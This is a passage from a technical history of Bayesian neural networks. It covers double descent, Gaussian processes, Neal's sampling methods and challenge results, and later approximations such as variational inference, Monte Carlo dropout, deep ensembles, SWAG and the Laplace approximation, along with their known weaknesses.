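CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a true error at most 24 percentage points above its training error, however many weights it had before compression. Memorizing 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, the amount of information in the labels. The bound is then above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The same formula can therefore give a useful bound for a network trained on real labels but not for one trained on random labels. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with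 millions of weights.

The bound applies whatever the training method. It explains why a compressible network predicts well, but not why training would find one. Wilson reports that larger networks tend to be more compressible after training, and calls the reason a "fascinating open question".

### Averaging and the double-descent peak

Wilson and Izmailov expected double descent to disappear from predictions that average over the posterior with a reasonable prior. They tested this on CIFAR-100 with an image-recognition network, ResNet-18, at a range of widths. Ordinary training showed double descent, especially when they randomly reshuffled 20% of the labels. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network and averages predictions over samples from it, reduced the peak in error. MultiSWAG, which averages over several such Gaussians from independent training runs, removed the peak,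 and error fell steadily with width, with or without the reshuffled labels.

They expect performance to keep improving as a model becomes more flexible. This is a stronger prediction than Neal's claim, which required only that performance not get worse. In his robot-arm tests, the errors leveled off.

The experiment doesn't show that the benefit was specifically Bayesian. Averaging independently trained networks reduces the part of their error that varies between runs, whether or not the networks are treated as samples from a posterior. MultiSWAG also only roughly approximates the posterior of a large network. Wilson and Izmailov cite work by Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that a carefully tuned penalty on the squared weights can also reduce the peak.

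An exact posterior can even show double descent itself. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) proves this for networks whose hidden units only form weighted sums, so that the output is linear in the inputs. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the squares of the true weights add up to 1, and the targets have noise of variance σ². Let α be the number of training cases divided by the number of inputs. For α above 1, the expected squared error of the average prediction, measured against the true function, is

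σ² / (α − 1),

which becomes infinite as α falls to 1.

The trouble comes from the likelihood. This posterior treats the targets as free of noise, although they are noisy. Suppose instead that the likelihood includes the true noise and that the prior gives the weights the right overall size. For a large linear model, the expected error R is then the positive solution of

R² + (σ² + α − 1)R = σ².

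With σ² = 0.25, the two errors compare as follows:

| Cases per input (α) | Error if the model ignores noise | Error if the model includes noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.058 |

With the noise included, there is no peak on the other side of α = 1 either, and the error at α = 0.5 is 0.64. Averaging over a posterior therefore does not protect against a badly wrong assumption about noise. Neal's procedure reduced this risk by treating the noise level as a hyperparameter and sampling it along with the weights.

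The linear case also separates the effect of the prior from the effect of averaging, which Neal's comparison with maximum likelihood did not. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the average prediction over the posterior equals the prediction of a single weight vector, the one that weight decay finds at the right strength. The prior and the noise level alone remove the peak, and averaging adds only the error bars. For networks with nonlinear hidden units the two predictions differ, and averaging can also improve accuracy, as it did for MultiSWAG.

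### How much the prior does alone

Experience with large networks supports Neal's view that a small data set is no reason to use a small model. It also suggests that averaging over many weight vectors is less necessary for preventing overfitting, since a very wide network often predicts well with a single weight vector.

Some of the best evidence for the importance of the prior comes from experiments by Chiang and colleagues, which Wilson describes. They drew weights at random until they found a network with a low training error. The networks they found generalized about as well as ones trained in the usual way. This method is close to the rejection sampling that Neal used for his six data points, and each success is roughly one draw from a posterior. A single draw involves no averaging, and the method has no optimizer that could favor good solutions, so the most natural explanation is that,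 among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize greatly outnumber those that do not.

The design of the network contributes to this even before training. Wilson and Izmailov cite a result from Zhang and colleagues in which a simple classifier got 54% of CIFAR-10 test images right when given raw pixels, and 71% when given the output of a convolutional network with random weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so even random weights produce functions that suit images.

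Many researchers instead credit stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates each step from a small batch of cases. They think it steers toward the few good solutions among many bad ones. Wilson accepts that it can improve generalization but argues that it isn't essential, citing the random-search result and work by Geiping and colleagues, who trained large networks nearly as well using all the data at every step. The dispute continues. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (November 2026) credits Wilson and Izmailov with showing that averaging can remove the peak, but concludes that no existing framework has directly explained double descent in full generality.

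Averaging improves accuracy most near the peak, where a model has just enough flexibility to fit its data, and Neal's small robot-arm problems were not far from it. Averaging also matters at any width for estimating how uncertain a prediction is, because a single weight vector leaves out epistemic uncertainty. Wilson and Izmailov consider this omission the fundamental reason modern networks are so often overconfident.

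## 1996 to 2010: Gaussian processes take over and Bayesian networks become a specialty

Averaging over a network's weights had taken Neal hours or days of sampling. His limit theorem suggested that predictions for very wide networks could instead be made directly from the Gaussian process. By 1997 both Neal and MacKay were working on Gaussian processes.

### The covariance of an infinite network

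The shortcut requires a formula for C(x, x′), the average product of one hidden unit's values at two inputs. Williams, then at Aston University in Birmingham, derived it in 1996 for two types of unit. One is the error function, an S-shaped curve that looks much like tanh after rescaling. Write x̃ for the input with a 1 placed in front to multiply the bias, and let Σ be the prior covariance matrix of the unit's bias and incoming weights. Then

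C(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin[ 2x̃ᵀΣx̃′ / √((1 + 2x̃ᵀΣx̃)(1 + 2x̃′ᵀΣx̃′)) ].

With one input and all the prior scales equal to 1, this gives C(0, 0) ≈ 0.46, C(0, 1) ≈ 0.35 and C(1, 1) ≈ 0.59. The output bias adds 1 to each. After a noise-free observation of f(0) = 1, the prediction at x = 1 has mean 0.92 and variance 0.35. Step units with the same scales gave a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.875. An S-shaped unit changes less between the two inputs, so observing the function at one input constrains its value at the other more tightly.

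The other type of unit responds most strongly to inputs near a center u, with output exp(−|x − u|²/2σ_g²). If the centers have a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ_u in each direction, C(x, x′) is proportional to

exp(−|x|²/2σ_m²) exp(−|x − x′|²/2σ_s²) exp(−|x′|²/2σ_m²),

where σ_m² = 2σ_u² + σ_g² and σ_s² = 2σ_g² + σ_g⁴/σ_u². The middle factor depends only on the distance between the inputs. The outer factors shrink the hidden units' total toward zero far from the origin, where there are few centers. As the centers spread out, the outer factors approach 1 and the covariance becomes the same everywhere.

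With either formula, the matrix rule for Gaussian processes gives exact predictions. The slowest step is inverting an n × n matrix, where n is the number of training cases. This takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long.

Williams remarked that, "somewhat paradoxically", it may be easier to compute with infinite networks than with finite ones. The journal version, *Computation with Infinite Neural Networks* (Williams, 1998), limits the remark to Bayesian prediction. Finding one good weight vector for a finite network is routine, but averaging over its posterior is hard because a sampler has to explore every weight and may stop before reaching equilibrium. For an infinite network, the average over weights is exact, so only the hyperparameters need to be sampled. In the robot arm problem, that would mean sampling about five hyperparameters instead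 of those five and 82 weights.

The hyperparameters still need sampling or optimization. When many weights share an unknown scale, the hidden units are no longer independent, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply until the scale is fixed.

Williams also used a modified version of Neal's programs to compare finite networks with the infinite one on data generated from the Gaussian process. A finite network usually needed hundreds of hidden units to predict about as well as the infinite network, though ten were sometimes enough.

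### Doing without the network

The covariance function need not come from a network. Williams and Rasmussen (1995), in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, had already placed Gaussian process priors directly on functions and reported excellent results on several challenging problems. They tried both optimizing the hyperparameters and averaging over them with HMC. Neal (2004), in *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*, later asked, "Why not just get rid of the network"? The covariance functions of networks are rather complicated, and he thought simpler ones might do just as well.

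A popular choice, which Neal (1998), in *Regression and Classification Using Gaussian Process Priors*, used for both kinds of problem in the title, is

Cov(f(x), f(x′)) = η² exp(−Σᵢ ρᵢ² (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²).

Each input has its own ρᵢ, so ARD can detect irrelevant inputs as it does in networks. Suppose two cases differ by 2 in one input and agree in the rest. With ρ = 1 for that input, the correlation between their function values is 0.02. With ρ = 0.1 it is 0.96, so the input has almost no effect on the function's value.

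Classification is harder because class labels aren't Gaussian. The usual solution is to give each case unobserved "latent" values with a Gaussian process prior, then convert them into class probabilities. Barber and Williams described an approximate method in *Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Classification via Hybrid Monte Carlo* (1996). Neal instead sampled the latent values along with the hyperparameters, which converges to the exact posterior as sampling continues.

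Neal tested this on an artificial problem with three classes and four inputs, two of them irrelevant. After about 50 iterations, the irrelevant inputs had much smaller values of ρ than the others. With 400 training cases, the run took about 90 minutes and the model misclassified 13% of 600 test cases, close to the result for a similar Bayesian neural network. With 100 training cases, the run took about 7 minutes and the error was 19%. Four times the data took about 13 times as long, rather than the 64 times that n³ implies, because calculations that grow as n² dominate in small problems.

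The broadest early comparison was in Carl Rasmussen's 1996 doctoral thesis. According to Neal, Rasmussen found that Gaussian processes outperformed several other methods on a range of problems. The other methods included MARS, which fits a function from pieces joined at chosen points, and neural networks trained with early stopping. Those networks weren't Bayesian, and in Neal's own test the Gaussian process and the Bayesian neural network did about equally well. This suggests that Gaussian processes displaced Bayesian neural networks because they were more convenient, not more accurate.

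Geostatisticians had long used Gaussian process models under the name "kriging", and O'Hagan had proposed a Bayesian version for regression in 1978. Neal (1997), in *Monte Carlo Implementation of Gaussian Process Models for Bayesian Regression and Classification*, thought computing time might partly explain why few people had used them as a general method. Computers in the 1970s might have limited them to about a hundred cases, whereas those of 1997 could handle a thousand or more.

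As a further explanation, Neal speculated in 1998 that people may confuse the true function with the best prediction of it, and so choose a model as simple as the prediction they expect. His 2004 tutorial illustrated the difference with a Bayesian neural network that had 100 hidden units and was trained on ten points. The average of 20 functions drawn from its posterior was smoother than some of those functions. A complicated model can therefore make simple predictions when data are scarce.

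MacKay wondered in the late 1990s whether the field had "thrown the baby out with the bath water" in moving from neural networks to Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process with a given covariance function only smooths the data and doesn't discover hidden features. Neal acknowledged that a Gaussian process can't represent the belief that a function jumps at some unknown place, and that it has difficulty with functions that are smooth in some regions and rough in others. He saw two remedies: returning to networks with heavy-tailed priors, or letting the hyperparameters vary across the input space, as Mark Gibbs had done in 1997.

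### Neal's software and the 2003 challenge

Neal has distributed his programs since 1995, and in 1997 he added Gaussian processes to the framework that already included neural networks. The package later included models for clustering too. In the notice to the November 2004 version, Neal (2004) allowed anyone to copy, modify and use the software for any purpose, but warned that he had written it only for research.

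Sampled networks had their most public success in a contest at NIPS 2003, a leading machine learning conference. Guyon, Gunn and colleagues describe the contest's design in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*. Entrants had to sort cases into two classes in each of five data sets, whose subjects included mass spectrometry, drug discovery and handwritten digits. Each data set had between 500 and 100,000 inputs and between 100 and 6,000 training cases. The organizers hid the origin of the data and added useless inputs, called probes, that resembled the real ones. In the data set with 500 inputs, 96% were probes.

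The contest lasted 13 weeks and attracted 78 research groups, 20 of which qualified for the main ranking on December 1. The score rewarded accuracy first, then the use of few inputs. Neal and Jianguo Zhang won. These are some of the leading entries, with the error averaged over the two classes and the five data sets:

| Entry | Error | Share of inputs used |
|---|---|---|
| Neal and Zhang, Bayesian networks and diffusion trees | 6.84% | 80.3% |
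| Neal, Bayesian networks with few inputs | 8.20% | 4.7% |
| Neal, Bayesian networks with many inputs | 8.21% | 60.3% |
| Torkkola and Tuv, kernel method | 9.07% | 22.5% |
| Chen, kernel method | 9.31% | 24.9% |

Neal and Zhang first reduced each data set to at most a few hundred inputs, either by testing each input separately or by using principal component analysis, which combines correlated inputs into fewer new ones. They then trained Bayesian networks with ARD priors on the reduced inputs, so ARD was never applied to 100,000 inputs at once. Still, the two steps together selected inputs well in the entry that used few of them, where only 2.9% were probes.

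The winning entry also used Dirichlet diffusion trees, Neal's Bayesian method for arranging cases in a hierarchy of clusters. Neal and Zhang built the trees from the test inputs as well as the training data, which the rules allowed but only one other group did. This probably accounted for part of the winning margin, but Neal's entries without the trees still had lower errors than the best-scoring entry from any other team. Skill may also have mattered, because Guyon and colleagues found that groups using the same type of classifier got significantly different results, and suspected that the choice of hyperparameters was important.

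A week later, entrants could submit again after training on the validation cases too. Neal and Zhang's error fell to 6.48%, and they won again.

### Predicting how cells splice genes

Predicting alternative splicing, a process in biology, was another problem with many inputs and few cases. When a cell copies a gene into RNA, it can keep or leave out certain segments, called exons, and so make different proteins from one gene. The data covered 3,665 exons, each described by 1,014 features of the RNA. For each of four types of mouse tissue, a model had to give the probabilities of more inclusion of the exon, more exclusion, and no change.

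Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, later used this problem to compare Bayesian networks with dropout, a cheaper method that randomly switches off hidden units during training. They measured "code quality", which is zero for a model that always predicts the average probabilities and rises as its predictions approach the laboratory measurements:

| Method | Code quality (bits) |
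|---|---|
| Neural network with early stopping | 440 |
| Regression on reduced inputs | 463 |
| Support vector machine on reduced inputs | 487 |
| Neural network with dropout | 567 |
| Bayesian neural network | 623 |

Dropout closed about 70% of the gap between the conventional network and the Bayesian one. Srivastava and colleagues had expected the Bayesian network to win, and called its way of weighting models more correct. They produced only the dropout score themselves and took the others from an earlier study, using the same five-way split of the data.

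The result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from averaging, because such networks could also have priors designed for the problem. *AVISPA* (2013), which describes a web tool for predicting splicing, used a Bayesian network with 20 hidden units to model differences between tissues. Its prior favored leaving out most connections between the features and the hidden units, and its predictions came from 5,000 sampled networks. Adding up to ten more hidden units made no significant difference. A deep network by Leung and colleagues later outperformed the Bayesian approach to splicing, according to the 2020 review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning‐aided drug discovery in central nervous system diseases*.

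### HMC spreads to other models

Far more people eventually used Neal's sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), than used his networks. Statisticians had taken up MCMC around 1990, especially Gibbs sampling. Neal estimated that HMC could be hundreds or thousands of times faster on networks than simple versions of the Metropolis algorithm. But it was harder to use, because users had to supply the gradient of the log posterior and choose a step size and trajectory length.

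In a 2011 review, Neal explained Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to statisticians in general terms, with networks as only one application. The same year, Matthew Hoffman and Andrew Gelman introduced the No-U-Turn sampler, which chooses the trajectory length automatically. The right length depends on the shape of the posterior. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a trajectory that starts at the center turns back after about 16 steps of size 0.1. If the standard deviation is 10, it turns back after about 157 steps of the same size.

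Hoffman and Gelman's sampler extends the path until its two ends start to approach each other, because further steps would waste time. It extends the path forward or backward at random, doubling its length each time, and then selects a state from the path by a rule that preserves the posterior. Stopping a forward-only trajectory at the same point would break detailed balance, since a trajectory starting from the other end might stop somewhere else. The sampler also adjusts the step size during an initial warm-up period.

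Stan, a free program first released in 2012, made this sampler its standard method. Users write down a statistical model, and Stan computes the slopes by automatic differentiation, a generalization of backpropagation. This made HMC a routine tool for models such as multilevel regressions, whose parameters usually have a clear meaning.

### Why most researchers looked elsewhere

Bayesian networks were accurate enough to win contests, so poor predictions can't explain why so few people used them. Participants gave several other reasons, but how much each one mattered has to be inferred.

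One was the difficulty of sampling. In 2004 Neal told an audience of machine learning researchers that MCMC was "still largely an art" and often took substantial effort. He said that for hard problems it produces only a "best guess" at the true posterior. Someone without Neal's experience might reasonably have doubted that they could repeat his results.

Choosing a prior was another obstacle, because most weights have no plain meaning. In *Priors for Neural Networks*, written for statisticians, Lee pointed out that two networks with completely different weights can compute nearly the same curve. A prior that treats all weight values as equally plausible doesn't solve the problem. Once a unit's incoming weights are large enough to turn it into a step, making them larger hardly changes the fit. The likelihood then stays above zero over an infinite region, so the posterior has no finite total.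 Lee fitted ozone measurements with five priors and got average predictions that ranged from very smooth to quite irregular. Neal's prior could produce either, depending on settings the user had to choose.

Kernel methods, which compare cases through a function much like a covariance function, were also strong competitors. The best known is the support vector machine, which separates classes using only some of the training cases. Neal acknowledged that it was often much faster than a Gaussian process, though it gave no probabilities. Seven of the nine leading teams that Guyon and colleagues listed from the 2003 challenge used kernel methods, and only two used neural networks of any kind. Bayesian networks probably suffered from this wider loss of interest in neural networks as well as from their own difficulties.

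When large networks returned to favor, the computation needed to average over many networks became harder to accept. Srivastava and colleagues recommended Bayesian networks for fields where data are scarce, such as medical diagnosis and genetics, but considered them slow to train and difficult to scale up. Prediction also required more computation, since averaging over 5,000 sampled networks takes 5,000 times as much as using a single network of the same size for each new case.

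## 2011 to 2026: cheaper approximations for deep networks

Neal's sampler needs a pass through the training data for almost every step, and few people had the computing power to do this for an image-recognition network with millions of weights and a million training images. From 2011, researchers looked for ways to average over many plausible networks with little more computation than training one takes. Most of their methods replace the posterior with a distribution that is easy to sample. Several use a Gaussian around a single peak, the approximation that Neal considered least safe for wide networks.

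### A mean and a variance for every weight

Hinton and van Camp could compute the expected error of a network with noisy weights only if it had one hidden layer and linear outputs. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves removed this restriction by drawing weights at random and averaging the resulting errors, which works for most networks. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues developed this method into an algorithm called Bayes by Backprop.

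As in Hinton and van Camp's scheme, the distribution that stands in for the posterior, q(w), gives each weight an independent Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training adjusts them all to minimize

F = KL(q ‖ P) − E_q[log P(D | w)],

where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. KL(q ‖ P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the net message length in that scheme and measures how far q is from the prior. The other term measures how badly the sampled networks fit the data. By Bayes' rule,

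F = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log P(D).

Since P(D) doesn't depend on q, minimizing F brings q as close to the posterior, by this measure, as independent Gaussians can get.

To compute the slope of F, the program draws ε from a standard Gaussian and sets w = μ + σε. Backpropagation then gives g, the slope of the error with respect to w. The error's slope is also g with respect to μ, and gε with respect to σ. The method stores two numbers per weight instead of one, and Blundell and colleagues found that each training iteration took about twice as long as with dropout.

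Treating the weights as independent can badly distort the uncertainty. Suppose the posterior for two weights is the narrow ridge that Neal used to illustrate random walks, where each weight has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.98. F heavily penalizes q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so q shrinks to fit inside the ridge, and each weight's standard deviation falls to 0.20. A prediction equal to the sum of the weights has a standard deviation of 1.99 under the posterior but only 0.28 under q.

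Graves tested the method on speech recordings, using a network with 139,536 weights to identify individual sounds. The error rate was 23.8% with learned noise on the weights, 25.4% with a fixed amount of noise, and 27.1% with neither noise nor a penalty. Learning the noise took 384 passes through the data, compared with 44 for the unpenalized network. But Graves recommended using the single most probable weight vector for prediction, because it seemed to work well in practice. This keeps the benefit of the prior but loses the epistemic uncertainty that comes from averaging over weight vectors.

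Blundell and colleagues did average over sampled networks. They tested two priors on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers. These are the percentages of 10,000 test images that each method misclassified:

| Hidden units per layer | Ordinary training | Dropout | Variational, Gaussian prior | Variational, mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.83 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.36 |
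| 800 | 1.84 | 1.33 | 1.99 | 1.34 |
| 1,200 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 2.04 | 1.32 |

The mixture prior combines a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one, so under this prior most weights are close to zero and a few are large. In this it resembles Neal's heavy-tailed priors, though its variance is finite. At the larger widths, its error differed from dropout's by at most four images, which is too few to rank the methods. With the plain Gaussian prior, the error rose as the network widened, which Neal's theory of exact averaging does not predict.

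Neal sampled the hyperparameters along with the weights, and Graves set them to the values that best suited the current q. Blundell and colleagues fixed them in advance because learning them made results worse. A learned prior has so few parameters that it quickly adapts to the poor weights at the start of training, and then keeps the weights near those values. The user therefore has to choose the hyperparameters. Blundell and colleagues tried standard deviations between 0.0003 and 0.0025 for the narrow Gaussian, while the default in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, is 0.1.

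### Leaving dropout on

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, described Monte Carlo dropout, a way to get error bars from dropout networks with no change to how they are trained. Users of dropout normally leave every hidden unit on when they make predictions. Gal and Ghahramani instead passed each new input through the network repeatedly, switching off a different random set of units each time, and used the average output as the prediction. They calculated the error bar from the variance of the outputs plus a constant for noise. In one example, ten passes were enough for a reasonable estimate.

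In a network with one hidden layer, where each hidden unit stays on with probability p, the variance across passes is

p(1 − p) Σⱼ vⱼ² hⱼ(x)².

Gal and Ghahramani justified the procedure as variational inference. Their approximating distribution q sets random columns of each weight matrix to zero and leaves the rest at their fitted values. Drawing one such network for each training case gives the usual dropout error, and the KL term becomes approximately a weight-decay penalty. Minimizing the two together is ordinary dropout training. The distribution q approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, in which the output of one Gaussian process is the input to the next. They cited Neal's limit but pointed out that the Gaussian process's properties don't easily carry over to finite networks.

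One of their tests used about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii. Far beyond the data, a network with dropout switched off for prediction gave a senseless value with no indication of uncertainty. Repeated passes with dropout on gave an equally poor average but wide error bars. The error bars kept growing with distance from the data for rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They stayed bounded for tanh units because tanh levels off.

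Monte Carlo dropout gave the test data a higher probability than Graves's method on all ten regression data sets. For Boston housing, the average log probability was −2.46 with Monte Carlo dropout and −2.90 with Graves's method. Gal and Ghahramani reran the housing test with the dropout rate set to zero and got −2.59, so about 70% of the gain came from something other than dropout, perhaps better tuning of the noise level.

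### Five training runs

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained about five copies of a network and averaged their predictions, without approximating a posterior. Each copy started from different random weights and was trained on the data in a different order. Training each copy on a random resample of the data made results worse, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases.

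For numerical targets, each network outputs a mean μₘ(x) and a noise variance σₘ²(x), and training maximizes the probability of the observed targets. The ensemble's variance is the average of the σₘ² plus the variance of the μₘ. If five networks predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, each with a noise variance of 0.04, the ensemble's variance is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. The 0.04 is aleatoric uncertainty, and the 0.02, which comes from disagreement among the networks, is epistemic uncertainty.

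On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one network misclassified 22.2% of test images, five together 19.1%, and ten 18.7%. The negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer), fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. Most of the benefit comes from the first five networks. Five networks need five times as much computation for training and prediction as one, and five times as much storage, though the runs can proceed in parallel.

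The ensembles also matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout on this measure in nearly all ten regression problems, but their average predictions were often slightly less accurate. The ensembles could learn a different noise level for each input, while the dropout networks used one level throughout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training the networks separately.

Neal considered it important to reach several peaks of the posterior. Ensembles can do this, unlike most other approximations that need little computation, but they weight every training run equally. If one explanation of the data has a posterior probability of 90% and another has 10%, and training is equally likely to end at either, the ensemble will give them about equal weight. For this reason, Neal had warned against pooling sampling runs stuck at separate peaks.

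### Gaussians fitted after training

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, built a Gaussian from the path the weights take during training. Their method, SWAG, starts from a trained network and continues training with a constant, fairly high learning rate, so the weights keep moving around the solution instead of settling. It saves the weights at intervals and uses their average as the Gaussian's mean. The covariance is the average of two estimates. One contains only the variance of each weight. The other uses the last K deviations from the running average, so it includes correlations between weights, but only in K directions.

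This requires storing K + 2 vectors the size of the network, while a full covariance matrix for a million weights would have a trillion entries. To predict, Maddox and colleagues averaged 30 networks drawn from the Gaussian. They compared SWAG with ensembles on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Method | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 3 ordinary networks | 0.6922 |
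| One SWAG Gaussian | 0.6595 |
| Ensemble of 5 ordinary networks | 0.6478 |
| Ensemble of 3 SWAG Gaussians | 0.6178 |

One SWAG run performed nearly as well as five ordinary networks with a fifth of the training computation. But it needed six times as many passes for each prediction, so which approach uses less computation overall depends on how many predictions one makes.

The SWAG Gaussian closely matched the shape of the posterior along the directions that the training path explored. Those directions are a tiny fraction of the total, and Maddox and colleagues expected SWAG to understate the variance in a random direction. They also found that the assumptions behind a theory linking training paths to the posterior don't hold for deep networks, so the evidence for SWAG is mainly experimental.

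The Laplace approximation, which MacKay used in 1992, fits a Gaussian at a peak of the posterior. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers had neglected it because they wrongly believed it was computationally demanding, hard to program and inaccurate. The method can make a pretrained network approximately Bayesian without changing its weights.

The main obstacle is the size of the matrix of second derivatives. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its matrix has a trillion entries. Keeping only the diagonal leaves a million entries but ignores all correlations between weights. A Kronecker factorization builds the matrix from two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs, with two million entries in all. The version that needs the least computation treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain.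 It includes correlations between those weights but ignores uncertainty about which features the earlier layers should compute.

Predictions made by sampling weights from the approximation can be poor. The usual shortcut for the second derivatives treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near the peak, and the sampled weights may be too far from the peak for that to hold. Daxberger and colleagues describe a remedy that uses the same linear function for prediction, which gives MacKay's error-bar formula again. If only the last layer's weights are treated this way, the linear function adds no error because the output is exactly linear in those weights. The approximation also provides MacKay's evidence, which can be used to set the strength of weight decay.

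In their experiments, Daxberger and colleagues found that the Laplace approximation was competitive with variational methods and ensembles and required much less computation. They released software for it, and *laplax* (2025) describes a newer package for research on such approximations.

### Too confident between clusters of data

Neal objected to Gaussian approximations of the posterior over weights but did not settle how much they harm predictions. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that approximations with independent weights can prevent the error bars from widening between two groups of data points.

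Their main theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, whose weights and biases are all independent Gaussians. Take two inputs, A and B, on opposite sides of the origin, joined by a straight line through it. At any point R on the line that is closer to the origin than both A and B,

Var f(R) ≤ Var f(A) + Var f(B).

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both A and B, it is at most 0.14 at R, however far apart A and B are. The same bound applies on a line perpendicular to the plane where one of the inputs is zero, if R is closer to the plane than both A and B are. Foong and colleagues proved a stronger result for Monte Carlo dropout that never drops the inputs. The variance is a convex function of the input, so between any two points it can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points.

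The proof starts by fixing the incoming weights. Since the output weights are independent, the variance is then Σⱼ Var(vⱼ) hⱼ(x)² + Var(b). The square of a ReLU is convex, because it is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, so the variance is convex too. This completes the proof for dropout, where the incoming weights don't vary. For Gaussian weights, Foong and colleagues separately bounded the additional variance from the incoming weights.

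A network with two ReLUs shows why correlations matter. Let

f(x) = b + v₁ max(0, x) + v₂ max(0, −x),

with independent standard Gaussian priors on b, v₁ and v₂. Someone observes f(−1) = 0 and f(1) = 0 without noise. The data force v₁ and v₂ both to equal −b, but b itself can still vary. The exact posterior variance of f is therefore zero at the two observations and 1/3 halfway between them. If b and v₁ had to be independent, the variance at x = 1 would be Var(b) + Var(v₁). That can be zero only if b doesn't vary, and then the variance halfway between the observations is zero too.

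Neither theorem depends on the prior or the training method, so better optimization can't help. Foong and colleagues compared the approximations with HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process in a test with two clusters of points. HMC and the Gaussian process agreed almost exactly and were much less certain between the clusters than at the data, while the variational method and dropout were equally confident in both places.

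A second hidden layer removes the limitation in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that both approximations can then come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function over a closed and bounded region of inputs. For Gaussian weights, the construction uses two units in the second layer. One computes the desired mean, and the other computes the desired standard deviation and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

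Training didn't find such solutions. With more layers, both methods were still often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters. Even when Foong and colleagues started the variational method from a solution with suitable error bars, further training removed the error bars, so minimizing F must be part of the problem.

They also tested the consequences for active learning, where a model chooses which cases to have labeled next. The data describe a ship's propulsion system. Each model began with five labeled cases and 50 times added the one about which it was least certain. These are the typical errors afterward, on a scale where always guessing the mean scores about 1:

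| Method | One hidden layer, chosen cases | One hidden layer, random cases | Four hidden layers, chosen cases | Four hidden layers, random cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Variational, independent Gaussians | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing cases by the approximate uncertainty was far worse than choosing at random. The variational method never picked a case from the clusters closest to the center. Foong and colleagues selected this data set because active learning had failed on it, so the result shows that active learning can fail this way but not how often it does. In 2020, Farquhar and colleagues reached a more favorable view of independent weights in deep networks, but judged them mainly by performance on classification benchmarks.

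### Wide networks that ignore their data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that for some networks and any fixed data set, the predictions of the best independent-Gaussian approximation converge to those of the prior as the width goes to infinity. This happens even though the exact posterior converges to the Gaussian process posterior, which depends on the data. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth with Gaussian noise of fixed size and priors scaled by Neal's rule. The hidden units must have a bounded slope and be odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, as with tanh.

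The cause is again the missing correlations. Reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit leaves the network's function unchanged, so each output weight vⱼ has mean zero under the exact posterior. The network fits the data through the correlation between vⱼ and the unit's value hⱼ. If they are independent, the average of vⱼhⱼ is the product of their averages, so q has to move both averages away from zero to fit the data. The KL term includes half the square of every such shift in a weight or bias.

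The size of the effect can be calculated for a network with one hidden layer, whose output is H^(−1/2) Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ(x), with standard Gaussian priors and no output bias. Raising the average output at x = 0 from 0 to 1 requires a KL term of at least √H, or 100 for 10,000 units. If the only observation is a target of 1 at x = 0, with noise variance 0.1, even a perfect fit would reduce the misfit term by only about 7 compared with the prior. The best q for 10,000 units therefore has a KL term below 7 and an average output below 0.07, whereas the exact posterior average for an infinitely wide network is 0.80.

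The general proof follows the same lines. The best q has an F no higher than the prior's, so its KL term stays below a limit that depends on the data but not on the width. This limit means that the mean and variance of the output can differ from the prior's only by amounts that shrink as 1/√H. With Gaussian noise, the misfit depends only on that mean and variance, so the gain from fitting the data vanishes. The KL term must then vanish too, and q's predictions become those of the prior.

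The bounds are too loose to predict what happens at commonly used widths, but the effect appeared in small experiments. With two observations, at −1 and +1, networks of more than 1,000 tanh units had average predictions within about 0.01 of the prior's.

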